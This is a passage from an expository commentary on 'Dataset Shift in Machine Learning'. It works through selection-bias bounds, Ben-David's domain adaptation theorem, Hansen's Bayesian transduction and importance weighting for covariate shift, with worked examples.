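The last term can't be negative, so p(v=1) p_tr(x, y) can't exceed p_te(x, y). Some positive p(v=1) satisfies this if and only if the ratio p_tr(x, y)/p_te(x, y) has a finite upper bound. Hein calls this the selection condition. The largest possible value of p(v=1) is the smallest value of the inverse ratio, p_te(x, y)/p_tr(x, y).

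For the mail stream under covariate shift, p_te/p_tr was 0.4 for messages with links and 1.6 for the others. Keeping every new message with a link and a random quarter of the rest would therefore give a sample with the same distribution as the training mail. It would contain 40% of the new mail, the largest share possible for a sample with that distribution.

A shift in the mean of a Gaussian violates the condition. If the inputs have variance 1 in both environments, and mean 1 in training and 0 in test, the ratio p_tr(x)/p_te(x) is exp(x − 1/2), which grows without limit as x increases. Hein shows that the condition holds on a closed and bounded range of inputs if both input densities are continuous, the test density is positive throughout, and p_tr(y|x)/p_te(y|x) is bounded.

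The condition also implies that the test distribution's support contains the training distribution's support, whereas importance weighting requires the reverse. A bank that never lends to people under 21 satisfies the condition but has no evidence about whether they would repay.

### The selection index

To choose the more probable class, a classifier needs only to know which side of one half p(+|x) is on. Hein therefore works with η(x) = 2p(+|x) − 1, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the positive class is in the majority. The *selection index* measures how much selection favors positive cases at x:

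s(x) = (p(v=1|+, x) − p(v=1|−, x)) / (p(v=1|+, x) + p(v=1|−, x)).

It is zero when the two classes are equally likely to be selected at x. If this holds for every x, the bias is covariate shift. The value approaches 1 when almost all the selected cases are positive because negatives are rarely selected, and −1 in the opposite situation.

Theorem 3.3 relates η in the two environments. By Bayes' rule, selection multiplies the odds of a positive label by the ratio of the two selection probabilities:

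p_tr(+|x) / p_tr(−|x) = [p(v=1|+, x) / p(v=1|−, x)] × [p_te(+|x) / p_te(−|x)].

The definitions of η and s(x) turn these three ratios into (1 + η_tr)/(1 − η_tr), (1 + s)/(1 − s) and (1 + η_te)/(1 − η_te). Solving for η_te gives

η_te(x) = (η_tr(x) − s(x)) / (1 − s(x) η_tr(x)).

The theorem assumes that both selection probabilities are positive, so s(x) lies strictly between −1 and 1 and the denominator is positive. The two Bayes classifiers therefore agree at x exactly when

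|η_tr(x)| ≥ sign(η_tr(x)) s(x),

leaving aside ties, where either class is equally good. If selection favors the training minority, the right side is negative and the condition always holds. Selection can cause a wrong decision only by favoring the class that is in the majority in the training sample.

Suppose 60% of the approved customers at some x repaid, and the bank was three times as likely to approve someone who would repay as someone who would not. Then η_tr is 0.2, s is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, and η_te is (0.2 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.1) = −1/3. Only one applicant in three would have repaid, so the best decision changes from predicting repayment to predicting default. Predicting repayment would still be right if at least 75% of the approved customers had repaid.

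The cost of a wrong decision at x is |η_te(x)|, which in this example is the difference between being wrong two thirds and one third of the time. Averaging this cost over the test cases where the two classifiers disagree gives the total increase in error. Hein derives a simpler bound for when the bias is limited. If |s(x)| never exceeds δ, the increase is at most

δ P_te(|η_tr(x)| < δ).

With δ = 0.5, for example, only inputs where the majority class has a probability below 75% in the training distribution count. If these inputs make up a tenth of the test population, training on the biased sample adds at most five percentage points to the error of the Bayes classifier.

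Cases far from the decision boundary can therefore tolerate a lot of selection bias. Hein says the index only has to be zero at the boundary. This condition is slightly too weak, because close to the boundary, where η_tr is small, an index that favors the training majority must be at least as small.

The assumption that both selection probabilities are positive is essential. If the bank rejected every applicant at x who would default, all its customers there would repay, so their repayment would be consistent with any positive repayment rate among the applicants at x.

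### What the rejected applications add

The bank normally does not know s(x), but it keeps the applications it rejects, so it can estimate q(x) = p(v=1|x), the share of applicants at x whom it approved. The repayment rate among all applicants at x is

p_te(+|x) = q(x) p_tr(+|x) + (1 − q(x)) p(+|x, v=0).

The last probability is unknown but lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the bank approved 80% of the applicants at x. If 70% of those repaid, then at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of all applicants at x would have repaid, even if every rejected applicant would have defaulted. If only 60% repaid, the overall rate could be anywhere from 48% to 68%, and the bank can't tell from its records which decision is right. A training majority of at least 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% determines the right decision whatever the selection rule was.

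In Hein's notation, the two Bayes classifiers agree whenever |η_tr(x)| ≥ (1 − q(x))/q(x). He links this to the selection index in lemma 3.6, but both his own copy and the one in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues appear to print the inequality for the index the wrong way round. The derivation gives an upper bound. Wherever the training and test majorities disagree,

sign(η_tr(x)) s(x) ≤ (1 − q(x)) / q(x).

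The restriction to places where they disagree matters because the index can exceed the bound where they agree. Suppose 80% of the applicants at x would repay, and the bank approves all of them and almost none of the others. The index is then close to 1, far above the bound of about 0.25, but most applicants at x would repay in both populations.

Hein makes a similar slip in the remark after the lemma, writing that the bound is informative only when q(x) is below one half. It should be above, because below one half the bound would require a training majority of more than 100%. The formula that Hein gives next as an equivalent, p(x) < 2 p(x|v=1) p(v=1), has the correct direction.

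Requiring q(x) to exceed one half severely restricts the method. The average of q(x) over all applicants is the overall approval rate, so the share of applicants with q(x) above one half is less than twice that rate. A bank that approves 10% of applications can get a guarantee for fewer than 20% of its applicants. Hein also acknowledges that the region where q(x) exceeds one half may contain little of the test population.

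Estimating q(x) requires the overall selection rate, p(v=1), as well as a sample of unlabeled data. Hein's example is a trial of a new medical treatment, where researchers know who took part and what the wider patient population looks like, but have no records of the people who refused. They can estimate the ratio p_tr(x)/p_te(x), but they must multiply it by p(v=1) to get q(x). If the ratio is 1.2 and 60% of the patients invited took part, q(x) is 0.72 and a majority of 69.4% suffices. If only 10% took part, q(x) is 0.12 and the bound is useless.

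This approach follows the economist Charles Manski's work on partial identification, which means finding the range of answers the data allow instead of adding assumptions until only one answer is left.

### The checkerboard

The results so far concern Bayes classifiers, which a real learner can only approximate. Hein calls a method *Bayes consistent* if its error approaches the Bayes classifier's as the sample grows, whatever the distribution. With enough data, such a method can learn from the biased sample without loss if the condition in theorem 3.3 holds everywhere. A support vector machine has this property with a Gaussian kernel but not with a linear kernel, which restricts it to a straight boundary.

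Hein compares the two on a checkerboard of four squares, with noise-free labels and points spread evenly within each square. Only the share of points in each square changes between training and test, so this is covariate shift, and the Bayes classifier has zero error on both.

| Square | Label | Training share | Test share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | +1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Top right | −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
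| Bottom left | −1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bottom right | +1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

He trained each classifier on 200 points and repeated the experiment 20 times. The mean errors and standard deviations, in percent, were as follows.

| | Error on the training distribution | Error on the test distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear kernel | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 72.4 ± 17.0 |
| Gaussian kernel | 5.3 ± 2.6 | 7.9 ± 4.5 |

The linear classifier does much worse than guessing on the test distribution. A vertical line through the middle, with −1 on the left and +1 on the right, gets both bottom squares right and both top squares wrong, so its error is 20% in training and 80% in test. A rule that always predicts +1 would have a test error of only 20%, but it looks bad on the training data, where its error is 50%. Moving all the test points into the top squares would raise the vertical line's test error to 100%.

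The Gaussian kernel has to learn the top left square from about 20 of the 200 training points. That square contains 70% of the test points, yet the kernel's error rises only slightly. Noise-free labels make this easier than it would usually be. The book's contributors disagree about how far the advantage of flexible models extends.

The experiment also sharpens Zadrozny's earlier distinction between *local* learning methods, whose output depends only on p(y|x) when data are plentiful, and *global* ones, whose output also depends on p(x). She tested them on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark taken from census records, by making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training sample. As the sample grew, the harm from this bias shrank for logistic regression, which she considers local, but not for a support vector machine that tolerates some training errors, which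 she considers global.

Hein points out that the effect on a support vector machine depends on its kernel. A similar qualification applies to logistic regression, which is local only if its formula for p(y|x) is correct. With the two coordinates as inputs and unlimited training data from the checkerboard, logistic regression would, by symmetry, draw the same vertical line described above and have the same 80% test error.

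### Discarding doubtful labels

Hein recommends importance weights for models of small capacity under covariate shift, but he notices that this seems to conflict with his own bound. The weight p_te(x)/p_tr(x) equals p(v=1)/q(x), so it is largest where selection was rarest. If the bank approved half of all applicants, a customer from a group with a 10% approval rate gets a weight of 5, and one from a group with an 80% rate gets 0.625. But without an assumption about the selection rule, the labels from the 10% group are the least trustworthy. Hein leaves the conflict to future work. The two recommendations rest on different assumptions, since weighting is justified if selection depended only on x, and the bound is for people who don't know whether it did.

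His own method uses the unlabeled test data differently, assuming that two points are likely to have the same label if a path through regions dense with test data connects them. The algorithm links nearby points in a graph, then gives every point a value so that the values fit the training labels and change little between linked points. It omits links between training points, so labels spread only through the test data.

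Hein combines this with three ways of using the training labels. The first counts them all equally, and the second multiplies each label's loss by its importance weight. The third also uses the weights but discards labels where the estimated training majority is too small relative to (1 − q(x))/q(x). He relaxes this test to keep at least half of the labels in each class, so the guarantee no longer covers every label he keeps.

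The simulations use two overlapping Gaussian classes, centered at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with 1,000 training and test points in total and 20 repetitions. With random selection or covariate shift, the three treatments gave similar errors, and discarding up to half of the labels increased the error very little. To simulate general selection bias, Hein altered the training labels, mostly near the origin, by mixing in a second pair of classes whose boundary runs diagonally.

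He then chose each method's settings by cross-validation on the training data, and also recorded the lowest test error that any setting achieved. The table gives both errors in percent. Each range covers the results for the original graph penalty and for one reweighted to follow the test data.

| | Lowest test error of any setting | Test error of the setting chosen by cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
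| Separate unlabeled sample, all labels | 5.0–5.2 | 7.3–7.6 |
| Separate unlabeled sample, doubtful labels discarded | 4.8–4.9 | 5.3–6.4 |
| Unselected cases as unlabeled data, all labels | 5.5–5.8 | 9.0–9.6 |
| Unselected cases as unlabeled data, doubtful labels discarded | 5.2–5.6 | 6.0–6.3 |

Every method had a setting that worked well, but cross-validation on all the labels did not find it. Cross-validation scores each setting on held-out training cases, whose labels have the same bias as the rest, so it gives better scores to settings that reproduce the bias. Importance weights didn't help, because they correct p(x) and the problem was in p(y|x). Discarding doubtful labels removed many of the misleading cases from both the fitting and the scoring.

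Hein reports that discarding labels did significantly better than every alternative. This claim is convincing for three of the four combinations of graph penalty and unlabeled data. In the fourth, discarding labels gave an error of 6.4, but the spread of 3.8 across runs is too large to distinguish that clearly from an alternative's 7.3.

The guarantee also explains little of this success. The selection probability in this simulation never exceeds 0.6, so the strict bound requires a training majority above 83% even where selection was most frequent, and it is useless wherever the probability is below one half. The simulation supports the relaxed rule as a heuristic, but only on one artificial problem.

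### The need for further assumptions

Hein concludes that the general problem "cannot be solved without additional assumptions on the data-generating process". In the example of the bank with 80% approvals and 60% repayment, the rejected 20% might all have repaid or all have defaulted. The bank's records would be the same in both cases, but the best decision would differ, so the records alone cannot determine it. Hein leaves open which assumptions are natural, but suggests exploring causal relationships.

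Later researchers have tried other assumptions. *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* takes a minimax approach, minimizing loss under the worst label distribution consistent with statistics estimated from the training data. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, examines selection bias under the factorizable joint shift described earlier.

In Hein's terms, that assumption is a strong simplification because it makes the selection probability a function of x times a function of y. The ratio p(v=1|+, x)/p(v=1|−, x), and therefore the selection index, is then the same at every x. This leaves the bank with one unknown number instead of an unknown function.

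Rejected applications alone still can't determine the index, because for any value of the index, some function of x reproduces the observed distribution of applicants. But a few outcomes from the whole population would be enough to estimate it. Suppose the bank approved a small random sample of applicants and found that, at some x, a third of them repaid, compared with 60% of its ordinary customers at the same x. The index would then be 0.5 at every x.

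## Ben-David and Hansen on what unlabeled test data can and cannot tell a learner

Hein used a bank's rejected applications to limit how far the bank's repayment records could mislead it. Two other chapters treat unlabeled test data more generally. Shai Ben-David asks in chapter 5 how much such data reveal about a classifier's error on the test distribution, and Lars Kai Hansen asks in chapter 4 when the data should change a Bayesian learner's predictions.

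### Conservative and adaptive learners

Ben-David's learner has a labeled sample from the training distribution and an unlabeled sample from the test distribution. He proposes calling this situation *domain adaptation*. His standard for success is low, since training tasks "allow" domain adaptation if some algorithm can beat both constant rules, "always 0" and "always 1", on the test task.

A *conservative* learner chooses its classifier from the labeled training data alone, and uses the test inputs only to judge how well that classifier will do elsewhere. An *adaptive* learner, such as one that uses importance weighting, lets the test inputs influence the choice. Ben-David's theorem is about conservative learners, and he argues that no adaptive method is reliable without further assumptions. In his 2012 lecture slides, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, he concedes that results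 like his theorem mostly answer the question "When is domain adaptation not needed?"

### Measuring the distance between two sets of inputs

Under covariate shift there is a simple bound on how much worse a classifier h can do on the test distribution. Let e(x) be the probability that h is wrong at input x, which is the same in both environments. Then

Err_te(h) − Err_tr(h) = Σ_x (p_te(x) − p_tr(x)) e(x).

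Since e(x) lies between 0 and 1, the right side is at most the sum of p_te(x) − p_tr(x) over the inputs where that difference is positive. This sum is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. Ben-David states the same bound as lemma 5.1, using an L1 distance that is twice as large. In the printed proof he considers only one particular set of inputs. That argument does not work in general, but the lemma is correct.

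But no one can estimate this distance from samples without further assumptions. If we cut the interval from 0 to 1 into a billion equal cells and pick half of them at random, the uniform distribution on the chosen cells has a total variation distance of 0.5 from the uniform distribution on the whole interval. If we then draw 1,000 points from each distribution, we could detect a difference only if two points fell in the same cell, and the chance of that is about 0.25%. Otherwise the samples look exactly like two samples from the same distribution. The same problem arises with more data if the cells are smaller.

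Ben-David's solution is to stop considering every possible set. He fixes a collection 𝒜 of sets that matter for the task and defines the *A-distance* as

d_𝒜(P, Q) = 2 sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all sets A in 𝒜.

He and two co-authors had introduced this measure in 2004 to detect changes in data streams, where the sets of interest were intervals of real numbers.

The A-distance also measures how well a classifier from a limited family can tell training inputs from test inputs. Mix the two kinds in equal numbers, and use the rule that guesses "training" for inputs in A and "test" for the rest. Its error is

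ε = ½ (1 − P_tr(A)) + ½ P_te(A),

so 1 − 2ε = P_tr(A) − P_te(A). If ε* is the lowest error of any such rule or its reverse, then

d_𝒜(P_tr, P_te) = 2(1 − 2ε*).

Definition 5.7 in the book omits a factor of 2, so it gives half the value of definition 5.2, although the chapter calls them equivalent. With the factor restored, the distance runs from 0, when no rule in the family beats guessing, to 2, when some rule separates old inputs from new ones perfectly. In the mail stream under covariate shift, links occur in 50% of the old messages and 20% of the new ones. A rule that labels messages with links "old" and the rest "new" is wrong for 50% of the old messages and 20% of the new ones, so ε* is 0.35 and the distance is 0.6.

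If 𝒜 has a finite VC dimension, the sample needed for a good estimate depends on that dimension and on the accuracy required, but not on the number of possible inputs. A smaller sample is enough because the distance ignores differences that the sets in 𝒜 cannot capture. In the example with a billion cells, the distance based on intervals would be close to zero, even though half of the points that one distribution can produce never occur under the other.

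### The bound on test error

A distance between inputs says nothing about labels, so the theorem needs a second quantity. Let H be the family of classifiers that the learner may choose from, and define

λ = min over h in H of [Err_tr(h) + Err_te(h)].

Definition 5.9 should give the smallest combined training and test error of any single classifier in the family, but the book prints the test error twice and omits the training error. The proof uses the correct version.

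Let Δ(H) be the collection of all sets on which two members of H disagree. Theorem 5.10 is that for every h in H,

|Err_te(h) − Err_tr(h)| ≤ λ + ½ d_Δ(H)(P_tr, P_te).

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ.

1. If h is wrong about a test case, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So Err_te(h) ≤ Err_te(h*) + P_te(h ≠ h*).
2. The set where h and h* disagree belongs to Δ(H), so its probability can differ between training and test by at most half the distance. So P_te(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_tr(h ≠ h*) + ½ d_Δ(H).
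3. With only two labels, exactly one of h and h* is wrong wherever they disagree. So P_tr(h ≠ h*) ≤ Err_tr(h) + Err_tr(h*).

Adding these up gives Err_te(h) ≤ Err_tr(h) + λ + ½ d_Δ(H), because the two errors of h* sum to λ. Swapping training and test gives the other direction. The distance has to use Δ(H) rather than H because of step 2.

The argument does not require covariate shift, and it is still the standard introduction to the subject. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the bound the "cleanest mathematical entry point" and proves it with the same triangle inequality.

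The bound is also loose. There are four possible rules for the mail stream: flag messages with links, flag those without, flag everything or flag nothing. Under the covariate shift, flagging links has a 20% error on both old and new mail. No other rule has a smaller sum of the two errors, so λ is 0.4. Half the distance is 0.3. The theorem therefore guarantees only that this rule's test error is at most 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9, while its actual test error is 0.2. Even with no shift, the guarantee would be only 0.6, because λ adds the unavoidable error two more times.

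### Whether the learner can compute the bound

Ben-David says that perhaps the bound's most significant merit is that "it can be reliably estimated using the data available to the learner". This is true of the training error and the distance, but not of λ, which contains a test error, because the learner has no test labels. Stavropoulos (2026) writes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that λ "cannot generally be estimated without test labels".

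The training data show that λ can't be smaller than the lowest training error in the family, but they give no useful upper bound. A learner with some test labels could estimate λ, but could also use those labels to estimate the test error of h directly, and so would not need the theorem.

Ben-David does say in the same passage that his bounds are relative to a baseline classifier's performance, so he has not overlooked λ. But he also suggests running any algorithm, measuring its training error, adding the estimated distance and treating the sum as a guaranteed upper limit on test error. A reader who follows that advice will leave out λ, the one term that can make the guarantee worthless.

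λ is better read as an assumption that some single rule in the family H works in both domains. That is often plausible. A person who sorts last year's mail correctly can usually sort this year's too, which suggests that one good rule exists, though it may not belong to H.

Students will meet two more slips in corollary 5.11, which restates the theorem for finite samples. The second inequality has the training error on the left, where the test error belongs. The sampling term for the distance uses the VC dimension of H, but it should use that of Δ(H), which can be larger. For threshold rules on a line, the VC dimension of H is 1 and that of Δ(H) is 2.

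### The hundredth decimal digit

Ben-David's example 5.8 shows how much depends on λ. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if the hundredth decimal digit is odd and 0 if it is even. (The printed definition leaves out the words "is odd".) The training inputs are spread evenly over the numbers where that digit is odd, and the test inputs over those where it is even. H consists of threshold rules, which predict one label below some cutoff and the other above it.

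Covariate shift holds because one fixed function assigns every label. The training and test inputs are indistinguishable in practice, since the sets in Δ(H) are intervals and the two distributions give any interval nearly the same probability. Ben-David gives the distance between the distributions as zero, but the exact value is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Every label in the training sample is 1, so the learner predicts 1 everywhere and has no training error. On the test distribution it is wrong every time. The theorem still holds because λ is almost exactly 1. A threshold rule that predicts 1 for some share of the training inputs predicts 1 for almost the same share of the test inputs, so its errors on the two distributions add up to about 1.

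Overlapping supports would not help. Suppose both distributions draw 2% of their inputs evenly from the whole interval. Each can now produce every input that the other can, but a classifier that predicts 1 everywhere has a 1% training error and a 99% test error. Importance weights based on the true densities would fix this, but Ben-David objects that nobody could estimate those densities from a finite sample without restricting the possible distributions.

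Enlarging H does not solve the problem either. If H also contained the rule "predict 1 if the hundredth digit is odd", λ would fall to zero, since that rule is perfect in both environments. But Δ(H) would then contain the set of numbers with an odd hundredth digit, which completely separates training inputs from test inputs, so half the distance would rise to 1. The bound is 1 with or without the added rule. A larger family can lower λ while raising the distance, and the learner observes only the distance.

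The same problem affects transforming the features until training and test inputs look alike. The chapter lists this among its possible solutions, citing *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. It has worked for part-of-speech tagging, where the method represents each word by its correlations with common "pivot" words, such as determiners and prepositions, which behave similarly in different kinds of text. The distance and the training error can both be measured in the new representation, but λ cannot, so a transformation can increase it undetected. As *From Approximation to Emergence* puts it, making the inputs look similar "cannot create labels where there is no source information".

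### The impossibility results of 2010

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can avoid these terms in the worst case. They considered three assumptions: a small distance between the training and test inputs, a small λ, and covariate shift. A small distance and a small λ together are enough for a simple conservative learner. If it minimizes training error over a family of limited capacity, its training error is at most about λ, so theorem 5.10 limits its test error to about 2λ + ½ d_Δ(H). Covariate shift cannot replace either of the other two assumptions.

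In one of their examples, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The test inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The learner can only use rules that predict 1 below a cutoff and 0 above it, and the best cutoff for the training data is 0.7, with a 10% error. If the test labels are all 1, this rule is wrong on every test case. Reweighting the training data to match the test inputs leaves only the points above 0.9, whose labels are all 1, and the learner then makes no test errors.

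If the test labels are instead all 0, the learner receives the same data as before, but the ordinary rule is always right and the reweighted one is always wrong. λ is small in both cases, at 0.2 and 0.1.

This is not yet a fair criticism of reweighting, because covariate shift fails in the second case, where the labels between 0.9 and 1 have changed. The proof of the first theorem fixes this by placing the training inputs between 0.9 and 1 on the odd multiples of a tiny step and the test inputs there on the even multiples. No input then occurs in both samples, so covariate shift is compatible with either set of test labels.

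Each test prediction is right under one labeling and wrong under the other, so any classifier's two error rates sum to 1, and at least one of them is 50% or more. Therefore, for every algorithm and every sample size, one of the two labelings gives an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. The second theorem uses the same argument with the odd and even points spread over the whole interval, which makes the distance small and leaves λ uncontrolled.

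These worst-case results rule out a guarantee based on covariate shift and just one of the other two assumptions, but they don't show that adaptation usually fails. In the constructions, the label at one point carries no information about the label at a point right next to it, which is rarely true of real data.

### Later answers

One response is to assume that nearby inputs usually have the same label. Ben-David's slides describe a guarantee for nearest-neighbor classification, which gives each test input the label of the closest training input. The guarantee requires covariate shift and training data that are not too sparse wherever test data are common. Under these conditions, the expected error is at most twice the lowest possible error, plus a term for how often labels change abruptly, plus a term proportional to m^(−1/(d+1)) for m training examples with d features. With ten features,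 halving the last term takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as much data.

Without smoothness, a learner can need far more examples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that the necessary sample size can grow with the number of possible inputs, even if the learner knows a very small family of rules containing a perfect one for the test distribution and no input is more than twice as common in test as in training. For an error of 10% and a 10% chance of failure, their lower limit is √(0.6N) examples, where N is the number of possible inputs. That is about 812,000 examples for 40 yes-or-no features and about 9 × 10¹⁴ for 100. They also found settings where most of these examples can be unlabeled test inputs, so such inputs can provably help.

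Another response, from Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, is to let the learner reject the test set. The learner must usually accept when the training and test inputs have the same distribution, and whenever it accepts, its classifier must have low test error. One of their algorithms compares averages of products of features in the two samples, rejects if they differ too much, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the training labels.

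This makes some cases feasible that were not before. All previously known algorithms for computing Ben-David's kind of distance took exponential time, even for half-spaces, the rules that separate two classes with a flat boundary. The new algorithms avoid computing it, but they need training inputs with a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that some such condition is necessary. Without one, learning half-spaces in this way is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, and being able to abstain on individual inputs does not make it easier.

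But a learner that can refuse still depends on λ when no rule in the family is perfect in both environments. The 2023 guarantee is then a constant times λ plus a small error, and the same paper proves that no such learner can avoid a dependence on λ. In the digit example, the averages for training and test inputs agree to about 100 decimal places, so comparing them would give no reason to reject.

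The newest proposal improves the part of the bound that the learner can see. Stavropoulos defines the *shift multiaccuracy error* of a classifier h as

S(h) = sup over f in H of [P_te(h ≠ f) − Err_tr(f)].

Computing S(h) requires only training labels and test inputs. Applying the definition to h* gives P_te(h ≠ h*) ≤ Err_tr(h*) + S(h), and step 1 of the earlier proof then gives Err_te(h) ≤ λ + S(h). For the rule that flags links, comparison with the rule that flags everything gives S(h) = 0.3, and the bound on its test error falls from 0.9 to 0.7. A learner can also choose h to make S(h) small, which removes the older guarantee's separate training-error term, though the bound still includes the unobservable λ.

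### Hansen's condition for unlabeled inputs to matter

Hansen's learner is Bayesian. Like Storkey's spam filter with an unknown share of spam, it updates a prior distribution over its parameters θ and averages its predictions over the posterior. For squared error, the best prediction is the mean of y given everything the learner has observed, and that includes the input x whose output it wants to predict. The learner should therefore average over

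p(θ | x, D) ∝ p(x|θ) p(D|θ) p(θ),

where D is all the data, labeled or not. Hansen calls this *Bayesian transduction*, because the posterior is different for each test input.

He then sorts the parameters by where they appear:

p(x, y|θ) = p(y|x, θ₁, θ₂) p(x|θ₂, θ₃).

Here θ₁ affects only the outputs given the inputs, θ₃ affects only the inputs, and θ₂ affects both. Suppose there is no θ₂, and the prior treats θ₁ and θ₃ as independent. The posterior then splits into two factors:

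[p(θ₁) ∏ p(y_i|x_i, θ₁)] × [p(θ₃) ∏ p(x_j|θ₃)],

where i runs over the labeled examples and j over all the inputs. Predictions depend only on θ₁, so the second factor integrates to a constant, and unlabeled inputs have no effect however many there are. They can help only if the two parts of the model share parameters, or if the prior links θ₁ to θ₃.

The two models of the mail stream from the first section differ in this respect. If links become rarer in the unlabeled mail, the conditional model keeps the same probability of spam given a link. The generative model may lower that probability, because the same parameters determine how common links are and how strongly a link indicates spam. As before, the learner cannot tell from the unlabeled mail which response is right. Hansen's condition concerns the learner's model, so a learner can satisfy it by choosing a generative form and still be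 wrong.

Hansen proves that his procedure is optimal when the model is true and the prior matches the distribution from which the parameters are actually drawn. If the model is misspecified, a large unlabeled sample can dominate the likelihood and pull the shared parameters toward values that describe the inputs well but predict the outputs badly. He cites earlier work by Nigam and colleagues, who improved results by giving unlabeled data less weight.

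How a learner should use data from before a shift depends on how the prior connects the old parameters to the new ones. If the prior treats them as independent, the learner should ignore the old data. If only θ₃ has changed, the shift is a covariate shift, and the learner can use both the old and new data to learn about θ₁ and θ₂. An intermediate choice is a *drift prior*, under which the new parameters are probably close to the old ones.

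### Hansen's simulation

Hansen tests the drift prior by fitting a straight line to noisy samples of sin(x)/x. The old sample has 1,000 points, whose inputs have mean 1.5 and variance 9. The new sample has ten points, whose inputs have variance 1 and mean 3 (small shift) or 4.5 (medium shift). The test data come from the same distribution as the new sample.

All ten new points have labels, so the experiment does not test the value of unlabeled data. Hansen's condition implies that unlabeled inputs would be useless here, because the line and the input distribution share no parameters. The line's best slope and intercept change when the input distribution changes, because a line can't fit the curve. Hansen remarks that a covariate shift with respect to the true relationship is therefore a dataset shift for the linear model.

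Hansen compares two priors over 50 runs for each shift. The conventional prior pulls the slope and intercept of the new line toward zero, and the drift prior pulls them toward those of the line fitted to the old data. After the small shift, the drift prior consistently gave lower test errors, sometimes much lower. After the medium shift, the conventional prior did as well or better. He concludes that a learner may be able to use outdated data if the shift is limited.

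The size of the shift may not be the reason. Hansen's distributions determine the best line for each input distribution, and the last two columns of the table show how far that line's slope and intercept are from the two points the priors pull toward.

| Inputs | Best slope | Best intercept | Distance from the old line | Distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old sample | −0.06 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
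| After the small shift | −0.28 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 1.01 |
| After the medium shift | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The best line is closer to the old line after the medium shift than after the small one. The conventional prior does well after the medium shift because the best line happens to be almost flat and close to zero, which is where that prior pulls the fit.

A student could check this by adding 1 to every output. This leaves the shift unchanged, but the best line after the medium shift is now 1.04 from zero and still 0.42 from the old line. The drift prior should then do better after both shifts. Hansen averages over α, the strength of the pull, without giving a range, so anyone who repeats the experiment has to choose one. The prior's normalizing constant should be α/(2π), not the printed 1/(2πα), which gives too much influence to small values of α.

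## Weighting the training data: the book's four algorithm chapters on covariate shift

Four of the five chapters in Part III of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* assume covariate shift and give each training example a weight that depends on how common its input is in the test data. Chapters 6 and 7 mostly take the true weights as known and discuss how strongly to apply them. Chapters 8 and 9 estimate the weights from unlabeled test data.

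### Why weighting works

The first section gave the identity behind the importance weight w(x) = p_te(x) / p_tr(x) as a sum. For continuous inputs and the loss L(x, y) of some fixed rule, it becomes

E_te[L] = ∬ L(x, y) p(y|x) p_te(x) dx dy = ∬ L(x, y) p(y|x) w(x) p_tr(x) dx dy = E_tr[w(x) L(x, y)].

A learner can't compute the last average exactly, but the mean of w(x_i) L(x_i, y_i) over the training examples approaches it as the number of examples grows.

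As before, the training distribution's support must cover the test distribution's. If 10% of test inputs fall where no training input can, the weighted training loss accounts for only the other 90%, and the weights average 0.9 instead of 1.

Most methods that minimize a sum of losses can use the weights directly, and Gretton, Smola and colleagues give several examples in chapter 8. In a support vector machine, the weight multiplies the penalty for a point on the wrong side of the margin. In least-squares regression with a kernel, the usual solution (λI + K)⁻¹y becomes (λβ̄⁻¹ + K)⁻¹y, where K holds the kernel values between training points, λ is the strength of regularization, and β̄ is a diagonal matrix of the weights. A point with a large weight therefore gets less regularization. If a method can't take weights, one can resample the training data, selecting each point with probability proportional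 to its weight.

### A straight line through a cubic curve

In chapter 6, Kanamori and Shimodaira fit a straight line to data from the curve

y = −x + x³ + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. The training inputs follow N(0.5, 0.5²) and the test inputs N(0, 0.3²). The curve falls between about −0.58 and 0.58 and rises outside that range. About 95% of the test inputs lie on the falling stretch, but 44% of the training inputs lie on the rising part to its right.

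With unlimited training data, ordinary least squares would give the line y = 0.5x − 0.25. The best line for the test inputs is y = −0.73x, which slopes the other way. At the test inputs, the mean squared distance from the true curve is 0.203 for the first line and 0.004 for the second. Noise adds 0.09 to the prediction error of each.

The ratio of the two input densities is

w(x) = 3.64 exp(−(x + 0.28)² / 0.28).

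The weight w(x) is about 2.75 at x = 0, 0.42 at x = 0.5 and 0.01 at x = 1. Half the training inputs are above 0.5, but they have less than 5% of the total weight. Weighted least squares chooses the intercept a and slope b that minimize Σ w(x_i)(y_i − a − b x_i)², and with enough data it finds the best line for the test inputs. In Kanamori and Shimodaira's sample of 100, the weighted line was close to an ordinary fit to 100 fresh examples from the test distribution.

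### The cost in variance

Weighting throws away much of the sample. If n independent quantities have the same variance s², their weighted mean has variance s² Σw_i² / (Σw_i)². An unweighted mean of m such quantities has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*,

m = (Σw_i)² / Σw_i².

For the cubic example, the average of w² under the training distribution is about 2.39, so 100 weighted examples are worth about 42 unweighted ones. This reduction grows quickly with the number of inputs. If ten independent inputs each shifted by this much, the average of w² would be 2.39¹⁰, or about 6,200, and 10,000 weighted examples would be worth fewer than two unweighted ones.

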